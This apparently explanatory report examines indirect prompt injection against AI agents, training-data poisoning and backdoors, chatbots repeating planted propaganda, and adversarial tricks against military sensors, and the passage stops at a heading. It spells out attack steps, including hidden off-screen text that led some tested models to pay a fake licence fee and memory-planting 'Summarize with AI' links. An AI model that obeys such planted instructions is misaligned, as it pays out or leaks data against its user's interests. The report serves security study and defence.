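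Many studies count harmful-looking answers without checking whether the instructions would work. Hagendorff and colleagues gave their highest score only to guidance a layperson could follow, but three language models did the scoring. The people who checked FAR.AI's automated scoring had experience testing chatbots but not in chemistry or biology. The UK AI Security Institute has some evidence that the problem is real, because its jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

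Filters and bans don't protect open-weight models that people run themselves. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) found that the leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time on a set of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. Some open-weight models refuse reliably as supplied. In *aiXamine*, Qwen3.5 scored 98 or 99 against PAIR, higher than Claude-4.5, but such scores don't apply to copies whose refusals someone has removed.

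## What can hidden instructions in web pages, emails and documents do to AI agents?

Hidden instructions can lead an AI agent to pay a stranger, leak private data or favour the company that planted them. Planting text for somebody else's agent to read is called indirect prompt injection. Anyone can write such text, and thousands of web pages already contain it. Most of it is crude, and the best-protected agents now resist nearly all attacks in tests, including those written by experts.

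### From a planted sentence to a payment

The security company Zscaler found a live website that sets a trap for coding agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes how the site poses as documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. An attack through it would go as follows:

1. The attacker makes the site easy to find by filling it with search terms and linking to it from GitHub, where programmers share code.
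2. A user asks an agent to fix a coding problem. The agent searches the web and opens the page.
3. The agent's software passes the page's hidden text to the model. The attacker positioned this text far off the edge of the screen, where people won't see it, and put a similar message in JSON-LD, a format that describes a page to search engines.
4. The model accepts the text as part of its task. The text presents a $3 licence key as the way to get rid of an error.
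5. The agent pays by card, or sends about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. The site then produces a fake key.

If any step fails, so does the attack. The agent may choose another search result, or its software may strip out hidden text. The model may ignore the instruction or warn the user. An agent that cannot make payments, or has to ask before it does, may never complete the last step. The chance of harm is therefore a product:

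P(harm) = P(agent opens the page) × P(text reaches the model) × P(model obeys) × P(action goes through)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If all four were 50%, the attack would succeed about 6% of the time. Most experiments ensure that the model receives the text and measure only whether it follows the instructions, so their success rates are higher than the share of users who would be harmed.

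Zscaler tested the site on an agent that could browse and make payments. The agent had instructions to work independently and no spending limit, but the test used no real money. Four of the 26 models tested made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler calls its results "measurable real-world impact", which overstates what a sandbox test can show. The results do show that a plain hidden message can get some models to make a payment when no other safeguard prevents it.

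It is unclear whether anyone has lost money to this site. SC Media reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the small amount the site requested. The site displays its payment options to human visitors too, so even a payment of that amount might have come from a person. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, because it could avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit.

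A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official address. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it had other web pages for comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given only the fake site. The same model may therefore be much harder to mislead in an agent that checks a second source.

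### How much planted text is on the web?

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They reviewed the 27,860 matches, partly by hand, and found that only 12,075 were real injections. Many of the others were tutorials or articles about prompt injection.

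The real injections were on 9,676 pages, so the rate was

9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 pages per million

These pages belonged to 285 hosts, or about 11 per million. Searches of two other services, Censys and Shodan, which scan for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The extra cases help show what planted text looks like, but not how common it is, because the team searched those services specifically for it.

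Far fewer people are involved than the number of pages suggests. One injection, an instruction to tell a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, and the most common one is an instruction to return random numbers.

Site operators planted 80.6% of the injections in the main crawl. People who supply content to a platform, such as job advertisers, planted another 17.6%, and users planted 1.8%, for example in comments. Cases of an attacker planting text in a stranger's comment section were rare in this archive, although warnings about prompt injection often use them as an example.

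The table shows what the injections across all three sources were for. One injection can count towards several purposes.

| Purpose | Injections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system | 8,894 | Making it output random numbers |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Forbidding the use of a page for training |
| Exposing bots | 3,096 | Making an AI that fills in a form include a certain word |
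| Unclear | 2,632 | A general order to drop the current task |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | Demanding a positive review |
| Stealing information | 13 | Asking for secret keys |

Disruptive injections, which Khodayari and colleagues class as offensive, can also be defensive. A site owner who tells an AI scraper to produce random numbers may be trying to stop a company from copying the site. Some of these messages contain a demand for nonsense followed by a complaint about AI training. Attempts at theft were extremely rare, but 157 of the disruptive injections contained commands that could do damage, such as one to delete a database.

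Among pages with injections, 66% of those with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained one then. About 87% of all injections were invisible to people, often because the site's operator had put them in HTTP headers, the information a server sends along with a page. An agent that reads only the page's text never receives injections in headers.

### What a keyword search misses

A keyword search finds only the phrases on its list, so it can miss injections in other languages, disguised or new wording, and instructions inside pictures. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login, so the study covers little social media and no private emails or documents. A website could also show its instructions only to AI agents and send the archive an ordinary page. Eight pages per million is therefore a minimum for explicit written injections on the public web, and it is weak evidence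 of how common they are in the inboxes and shared folders that workplace agents read.

The search method also affects what the injections seem to have in common. Many of the phrases Khodayari and colleagues searched for were plain overrides, which tell the model to abandon its task and do something else. They were therefore bound to find many overrides, and 99% of the injections they found used one. An attacker doesn't need such a phrase to present a payment as a routine step in fixing an error, as the fake Python site did. The 99% figure describes the crudest attacks well, but defenders would be mistaken to look only for overrides.

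### How often do models obey?

To test whether the planted text works, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They gave each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and checked every answer by hand.

The models obeyed most often when they received the page as plain text, in 3.9% of trials. The rate for the three smallest models was 8.0%, or about 24 of 300 trials. Across all models, the rate fell to 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page, and to 0.2% when they received the server's full response. This is probably because code and structure contain clues that a sentence is hidden or out of place, and converting the page to plain text removes them.

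The rates are low partly because the longer formats overloaded some models, which then failed to produce a usable answer. This happened in 20.3% of trials with HTML and 25.8% with full responses. Excluding these trials raises the two rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, so the failures don't explain most of the difference. This correction may be too small, however, because the smallest models had the most trouble with long pages and were also the most likely to obey the hidden instructions.

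The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed the injected instructions in only five of 800 trials. They were also the most likely to point out the injection. In six trials across the study, however, a model identified the injected instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These trials did not involve agents with tools, so they cannot show how often planted text leads to a payment or a leak. They also used whatever text people had put on the web, much of which makes no sense as part of a summary, and a model that does not follow an instruction to print random numbers might still follow a believable request.

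Low success rates matter more on the web than in a chat window. Someone repeating a jailbreak in a chat has to keep typing and may lose their account, but an attacker who plants instructions in a web page gets another try whenever an agent reads it. If 10,000 agents open the page and 0.5% obey, the attack succeeds 50 times with no extra work. That figure is only an average, though, and if most of the agents run on the same model, an instruction that fails on one will probably fail on nearly all of them.

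### Pranks, marketing and a few criminals

In April 2026, Google described a similar search of Common Crawl. Google looked for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of the text, and then had people check the results. Some of the instructions it found were pranks that change an assistant's tone. Others came from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include extra context, or from businesses that wanted assistants to recommend them. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

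Google also found some malicious text. A few injections tried to steal data, and several sites contained commands to delete all the files on a user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and that most came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. It found no significant use of the advanced methods for stealing data that security researchers had published in 2025.

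The malicious category nevertheless grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google took this as a sign of growing interest, which is plausible, but it published no counts, so the rise could have been from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Two dates are also too few to establish a trend.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published more alarming examples in March 2026. Its twelve cases include hidden instructions for an agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, buy a subscription or make a donation. Unit 42 rates severity by the author's intent rather than the outcome, so a hidden comment instructing an AI to delete its database counts as "critical" even if no agent that reads the page has a database to delete.

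The most determined attacker in Unit 42's collection was selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Some used invisible or encoded text, and others repeated the instruction in several languages. The attacker labelled the methods in the code, which suggests they were working through a list of known tricks. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real advertisement checker.

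Different companies' reports can describe the same attacker. Unit 42 describes a site that tries to make agents buy running shoes, and Zscaler links that site to the GitHub account behind the fake Python library. Adding up the cases in both reports would therefore overstate the number of attackers.

Forcepoint, another security company, found ten further injections aimed at fraud, theft and destruction. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and inferred that attackers had organised tools. The repetition is weak evidence of organisation, because people copying the same example from a public article would leave a similar pattern.

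Other people plant text to influence an AI system that will judge them. In 2025, Lin found 18 research papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Khodayari and colleagues counted 48 injections that promoted job candidates, and Unit 42 found a personal website with hidden text describing its owner as extremely qualified. These authors and applicants don't have to lure an agent to their text, because a journal or employer asks for the document. The attack is therefore level 0 for anyone who knows how to hide a line of text. But none of these findings shows that the hidden text got a paper accepted or a candidate hired, and somebody who finds it may reject the paper or candidate because of it.

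### A button that plants a recommendation

Microsoft (2026) describes companies that put an extra instruction in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button links to an AI assistant, and the link's address includes a ready-written message. When a user clicks, the assistant receives a request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant's memory carries over between conversations, the instruction may affect its recommendations weeks later.

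Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different messages of this kind in links people had received by email. They came from 31 real companies in fields such as finance, health and law. One of the companies sold security products. The most aggressive messages were meant to store a whole sales pitch in the assistant's memory.

This is a level 1 attack because ready-made tools do the technical work. A website owner can generate the links with a free software package or a point-and-click page. Microsoft traced the links to such tools, whose makers advertise them as a way to get companies into AI memory. This supports Comiter's 2019 prediction that simple tools would let people without technical skills attack AI, though here the users were marketing departments and the attack needed no machine learning.

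Developers can defend against ordinary indirect injection by training a model to distrust instructions inside a web page, but these links avoid that defence because their message arrives as if the user had typed it. The user can notice the message, since its full text is in the link's address and appears in the assistant's input box. Users can also check and delete what their assistant has stored.

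Microsoft's evidence shows that companies are trying this, but not how well it works. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the message, or whether anyone received worse advice. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had earlier reported in its own Copilot.

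A company can also try to influence assistants by publishing false statements that contain no instructions. A defence that looks for planted instructions will not detect these statements.

### Attacks built by experts

Expert-built attacks can overcome obstacles that cruder ones don't address. Khodayari and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit of a commercial AI system that worked without the victim clicking anything. Unit 42 mentions HashJack, which puts the instructions after the # sign in a legitimate website's address. The attacker doesn't have to alter the website or build a convincing fake, but still has to get somebody to open the link.

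AI companies test their agents with expert attacks and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes a benchmark that the company developed with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed. The results below show how often an attacker succeeded at least once within 15 tries.

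| Model | Success within 15 tries |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is large, but Anthropic helped build the benchmark and published the comparison, so a test by an outside group would be more convincing.

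Anthropic also tested its models against attackers that adapt. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines automated search, machine learning and advice from people. In the browser tests, professional testers supplied the attacks. The models could reason at length before acting. The next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

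| Setting | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 tries per scenario | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer, 200 tries | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browsing, 10 tries | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The share of scenarios in which an attacker eventually succeeds is at least as important as the share of attempts that succeed. Only 0.56% of attempts in the coding scenarios worked, but a persistent expert got through in about a third of those scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch. But the coding attacker had trained on earlier models, so one trained directly against Opus 5 might do better.

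The most encouraging result is that no attack succeeded in the 129 browsing scenarios. This is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, so The Decoder's title, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is suitably cautious. The article also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

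A model that resists attacks in one setting may be vulnerable in another. Claude Mythos 5 came second on the benchmark, but 29.7% of the browser attacks succeeded against it when Anthropic turned off the safeguards, and none succeeded with them on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in OpenAI's results, where attacks typed directly into a chat rarely worked but those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. VentureBeat reported in its coverage of Opus 4.8 that other developers did not publish separate results for each setting, which makes their agents hard to compare.

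Resistance to indirect injection has improved quickly. In February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th try, even with safeguards, VentureBeat reported. Opus 5 failed in one of 14 such scenarios later that year, though the attacks may not have been identical. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for two later models, reports that resistance had improved again.

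These gains protect only people whose agents use the newer models and safeguards. Somebody who plants text on a web page cannot choose which agents will read it, but the same page can fail against every well-protected agent and still work on an older or smaller one. The harm then depends on what that agent can do. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani describes a browser AI that can only summarise as "low-risk". If it follows hidden instructions, such an agent might give its user a bad summary, while one with access to a bank card could send money to the attacker.

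## Can an outsider plant false material that a model learns or looks up?

An outsider can plant false material in a model's training data or on a web page that a chatbot looks up. Planted training data changes the model itself, but only once a developer trains on it, which may be months later. A false web page misleads any chatbot that finds it while searching for an answer, without changing the model. This second method is much easier, since it takes no technical skill and can work within hours. In both cases the material can be a plain false statement, without the hidden instructions used to hijack AI agents.

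### Buying part of a dataset

Most early research on data poisoning assumed an attacker who could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how a "relatively unskilled" outsider with little money could gain that ability.

The first method exploits the way researchers share large collections of pictures. The dataset LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million web addresses of pictures, with a caption for each. Anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download the pictures from those addresses. By then, some website owners have stopped paying for their domain names. An attacker can buy an expired name and put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the pictures after that gets the attacker's picture with the original caption.

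At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. To find out whether people still downloaded such lists, the team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months it counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. (Its server returned an error message instead of a picture, so it did no damage.)

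The team then tested the effect on a private copy of the dataset. It replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model of the same type as OpenAI's CLIP. The aim was to make the model give one particular picture a chosen wrong label, and this worked 60% of the time. Because an attacker cannot edit the captions, the team had to look for addresses for sale whose captions already contained the right words. It found enough for under $1,000.

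The second method targets Wikipedia, which many developers use as training text. They train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes on a published schedule, going through the articles in a fixed order. An attacker can therefore predict when the snapshot will reach a page, usually to within half an hour, and make a false edit just beforehand. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot may already contain it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits, without vandalising anything, that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. They say that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

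Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain trick and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements on it. Six of the ten datasets now come with a digital fingerprint for each picture, which lets a downloader reject any picture that has changed. But resizing a picture also changes its fingerprint. In one older dataset of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched their fingerprints, so a strict check would discard most of the data.

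### Why 250 documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a larger training set did not dilute the poison. The 250 planted examples that Rescorla found striking come from this experiment. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The bigger models generally received more text. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

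Each poisoned document started with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). The team wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

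420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest model the share was usually about 0.0035%, more than 20 times as high, yet the effect was similar. The effect depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than the percentage. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

The team says that it has not demonstrated a complete attack. It chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, but a model that occasionally writes nonsense is more a nuisance than a danger. Even the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive later safety training. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

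Souly and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that an attacker doesn't need more poisoned documents as training sets grow, but much weaker evidence that somebody could corrupt a commercial chatbot by putting 250 pages on the web.

### Poison that clean data makes stronger

Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists for other users, written by the model without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a message mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

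The team's explanation is that the poisoned lists are ambiguous. The name and the number task always appear together, so the model has no reason to connect German with the name in particular. The clean lists show the same task without the name and without any link to German, which leaves the name as the better clue. The team describes this with a simple statistical model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

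L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data on the same task. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to connect German with the task and with the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of about 3% on their own and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The team picked those values to illustrate the pattern, so the close fit to the measured 72% is not independent confirmation.

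This makes training data harder to screen. A company could test a suspicious batch separately, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with its own data. But an outsider would find the effect hard to exploit. When general instructions replaced the clean lists, the German answers disappeared. The attacker would have to know what the company's other data looked like and supply at least several hundred matching examples. The language experiments covered only the fine-tuning of two small models.

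### What an amateur would still have to work out

Buying a domain name or editing Wikipedia is level 0. Copying the gibberish recipe would be level 1 for somebody who had a ready-made set of documents. An attacker needs more expertise to make the poison do something useful, such as getting a chatbot to recommend a certain product, and to make that behaviour survive filtering and safety training. Designing such an attack is level 3.

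Poisoning also gives the attacker very little feedback. Someone who types a jailbreak sees within seconds whether it worked, while someone who plants documents has to wait for a new model. If nothing happens, the attacker cannot tell whether the developer filtered out the documents, never collected them or trained the effect away. An attacker can test the attack first by training a similar model, but that takes expertise and a lot of computing power. Repetition, which makes up for a lack of skill in many other attacks, therefore helps little here.

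### An invented hot-dog champion

An attacker who publishes false web pages avoids most of these problems. A chatbot with web search turns the user's question into a search query and writes an answer based on text from the pages it finds. The attacker needs a page that the search finds and the model treats as true, and can check the result by asking the chatbot.

In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easy this was. He describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* how he wrote an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website with few visitors, reporting the results of an invented contest in South Dakota. Answers from ChatGPT and Google then named him as the champion. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain says the work took 20 minutes and calls the trick "so easy a child could do it".

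Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so a new page about them has almost no competition. Researchers call a subject with few or no reliable sources a data void. The test is strong evidence that one person can fill a data void and weak evidence about subjects that newspapers cover every day. But plenty of questions with real consequences may also have few good sources, such as whether a small company is honest or a new food supplement is safe.

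### The Pravda network

The largest known attempt to feed false pages to chatbots is probably the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concludes that the articles are meant for machines, and quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

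NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It prompted each chatbot about each claim in three ways: asking whether the claim was true ("innocent"), assuming that it was ("leading"), and trying to get the chatbot to produce misinformation ("malign"). Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to articles from the network.

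Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result a few weeks later. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* they asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), four of which used the link to support a false claim. The team concluded that the chatbots had cited Pravda because they lacked better sources, and that there was little evidence of successful manipulation.

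### How the choice of questions changes the result

Much of the disagreement comes from the questions asked. Alyukov and colleagues asked three about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the answers linked to Pravda. They also got no Pravda links when they asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine. But when they asked the same question about Armenia, a subject with much less news coverage, Microsoft's Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its answers.

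Wording also matters. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots repeated this false claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the 32 answers linked to Pravda. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British think tank, varied the wording within a single study. It put over 300 questions about the war to four chatbots, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, reports that almost a fifth of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. According to Desmarais (2025), in *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds*, such sources appeared more often when the question was biased or malicious. (Citing a source is not the same as repeating a false claim, so ISD's figure says nothing direct about accuracy.)

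NewsGuard's headline figure combines all three kinds of prompt. A third of the prompts (150) were malign, and about 151 answers repeated a false claim, so malign prompts could account for nearly all of those answers. But not all of them came from malign prompts, because four of the ten chatbots also repeated a false claim when NewsGuard simply asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump.

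Alyukov and colleagues used exactly the same words about the effigy, but only six of their 32 answers linked to Pravda, all from Grok-2. Wording can't explain the whole difference, then. The two teams tested different sets of chatbots. NewsGuard's report had also been public for almost seven weeks by the second test, so a chatbot that searched for the claim could have found articles debunking it.

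NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* similarly says that its audits test claims in the month they are spreading. That is a good defence of its regular audits, but it applies less well to the Pravda audit, where some of the claims dated back to 2022. NewsGuard also defends the leading and malign prompts by saying that some people use chatbots to confirm their beliefs or produce propaganda. Such prompts are reasonable for finding out what a chatbot can be made to write, but less helpful for estimating how often ordinary users are misled.

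The results also depend on how answers are scored. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with only a warning to be cautious. Such answers are hard to classify. In a later test, Meta AI was asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally. It presented the false story as a magazine report and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

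NPR ran that test with NewsGuard and described it in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran, and used no malign prompts. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, a clear improvement on the 48% in NewsGuard's earlier audit. But both the questions and the chatbots had changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

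Results are much worse when researchers look for data voids, which are subjects that mainstream news has hardly covered. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The think tank Demos got results between these extremes when it studied claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of 3,000 answers supported the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from.

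| Study | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | A mixture of well-known and obscure claims | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | Claims from one Russian organisation | About 17% supported the claims |
| NPR | Recent claims, neutral and leading questions | About 25% failed to debunk the claim clearly |
| NewsGuard | Pravda claims, including malign prompts | 34% repeated the claim |
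| GDI | Subjects with little news coverage | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |

A single chatbot could produce most of this range. Suppose that it repeats false claims in 2% of answers on well-covered subjects and 70% on data voids. If one question in ten concerns a data void, the overall rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 70% = 8.8%

If half of them do, the rate is 36%. An audit's headline figure therefore means little without the list of questions.

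In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (December 2026), Greene and Shapiro reported a larger automated study in which leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested, especially when answering general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier high figures mainly to small samples. But a small sample by itself makes a result imprecise and does not push it upwards, so the selection of difficult questions seems a better explanation.

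These findings are reassuring for most users, because they probably ask about subjects with plenty of reliable coverage. But a determined attacker can choose the subject and, much as Germain did, invent a story that no newspaper has had reason to check.

### Manipulation or missing sources?

Manipulation and data voids can occur together, though Alyukov and colleagues treat them as competing explanations. A propagandist can fill a data void on purpose, as Germain did. The team's best argument that Pravda isn't doing this is that it copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind, whereas a network targeting data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. That is some evidence of the operators' intent, but a user who asks about Armenian laboratories may still find a Pravda article among the sources.

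The dispute also reveals little about training data. All four chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could search the web, and many of the failures NewsGuard describes came with links to Pravda pages, which suggests that those chatbots had looked the claims up. Pravda's articles could still reach future models through training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found rapid growth in links to the network on Wikipedia and X. As a precaution, at least one developer has removed the network's sites from a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes this step, which the model's developers believe nobody had taken before.

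Blocking the sites only partly protects chatbots that search. The Decoder reported that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's websites in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on the Russian social network VK. Whether Copilot had stopped quoting the websites is doubtful, since Alyukov and colleagues still got 28 answers with Pravda links from it on 22 April.

Ordinary search engines have the same weakness. NPR counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false claim without questioning it. By that measure, search engines failed more often than chatbots. The unrequested AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims most of the time. Someone who plants a false page may therefore have more success with these summaries than with a chatbot.

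## Do simple tricks defeat military sensors and target recognition?

Simple tricks have fooled experimental military systems, but it is unclear how well they work against the systems armies use in war. US Marines got past a detection system with methods that included hiding under a cardboard box. In laboratory tests, adding static to a recording disrupted voice recognition more than a sophisticated attack did. But crude tampering is often easy to notice, and an army that notices it can retrain its models. Russia has covered bombers with tyres during its war in Ukraine, but public evidence doesn't show that the tyres made an AI-guided weapon miss.

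### RAND's imaginary search

The most detailed public tests come from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett, Lohn and colleagues imagined US forces searching for a valuable piece of enemy equipment. AI models sort through camera images, radar pictures and intercepted radio messages, and people check only what the models flag, so the enemy tries to make the models miss the equipment.

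Zhang and colleagues assumed that the enemy would have to change something physical, such as a vehicle's appearance or a radio signal, because an enemy who could alter data inside US military computers could also do more destructive things there. In many of the experiments, however, they changed image or sound files directly and gave the attacker a full copy of the model. They describe these conditions as the best case for the attacker, so the attacks that failed are more informative than those that succeeded.

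### How much does secrecy help?

The first experiment measured how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge. The team trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, such as cars and ships. The network labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The attack was a one-step version of the method Lohn's team used on the photograph of Healy Hall, but it did not aim for a particular wrong label. Attackers without a copy of the network trained a substitute and used it to calculate the changes to the pictures.

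| What the attacker had | Model's accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| A full copy of the model | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would give 10%, so the model was nearly useless in every case. Secrecy helped only a little, though this may be because the test was too easy for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so uniform that the substitute closely resembled the original. Blurring the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different camera raised the model's accuracy under attack from 18% to 20%. A real enemy's pictures could differ from the US military's much more than the blurred pictures differed from the originals.

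The team also tried two defences. In the first, the military splits its training data among three models and switches to a spare if somebody steals the one in use. Each of these weaker models scored 10% to 12% when an outsider attacked it, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data. The second defence rearranges each picture's pixels in a way the enemy would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective but lowered the model's accuracy when not under attack by 20%.

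### Printed patches on a Jeep

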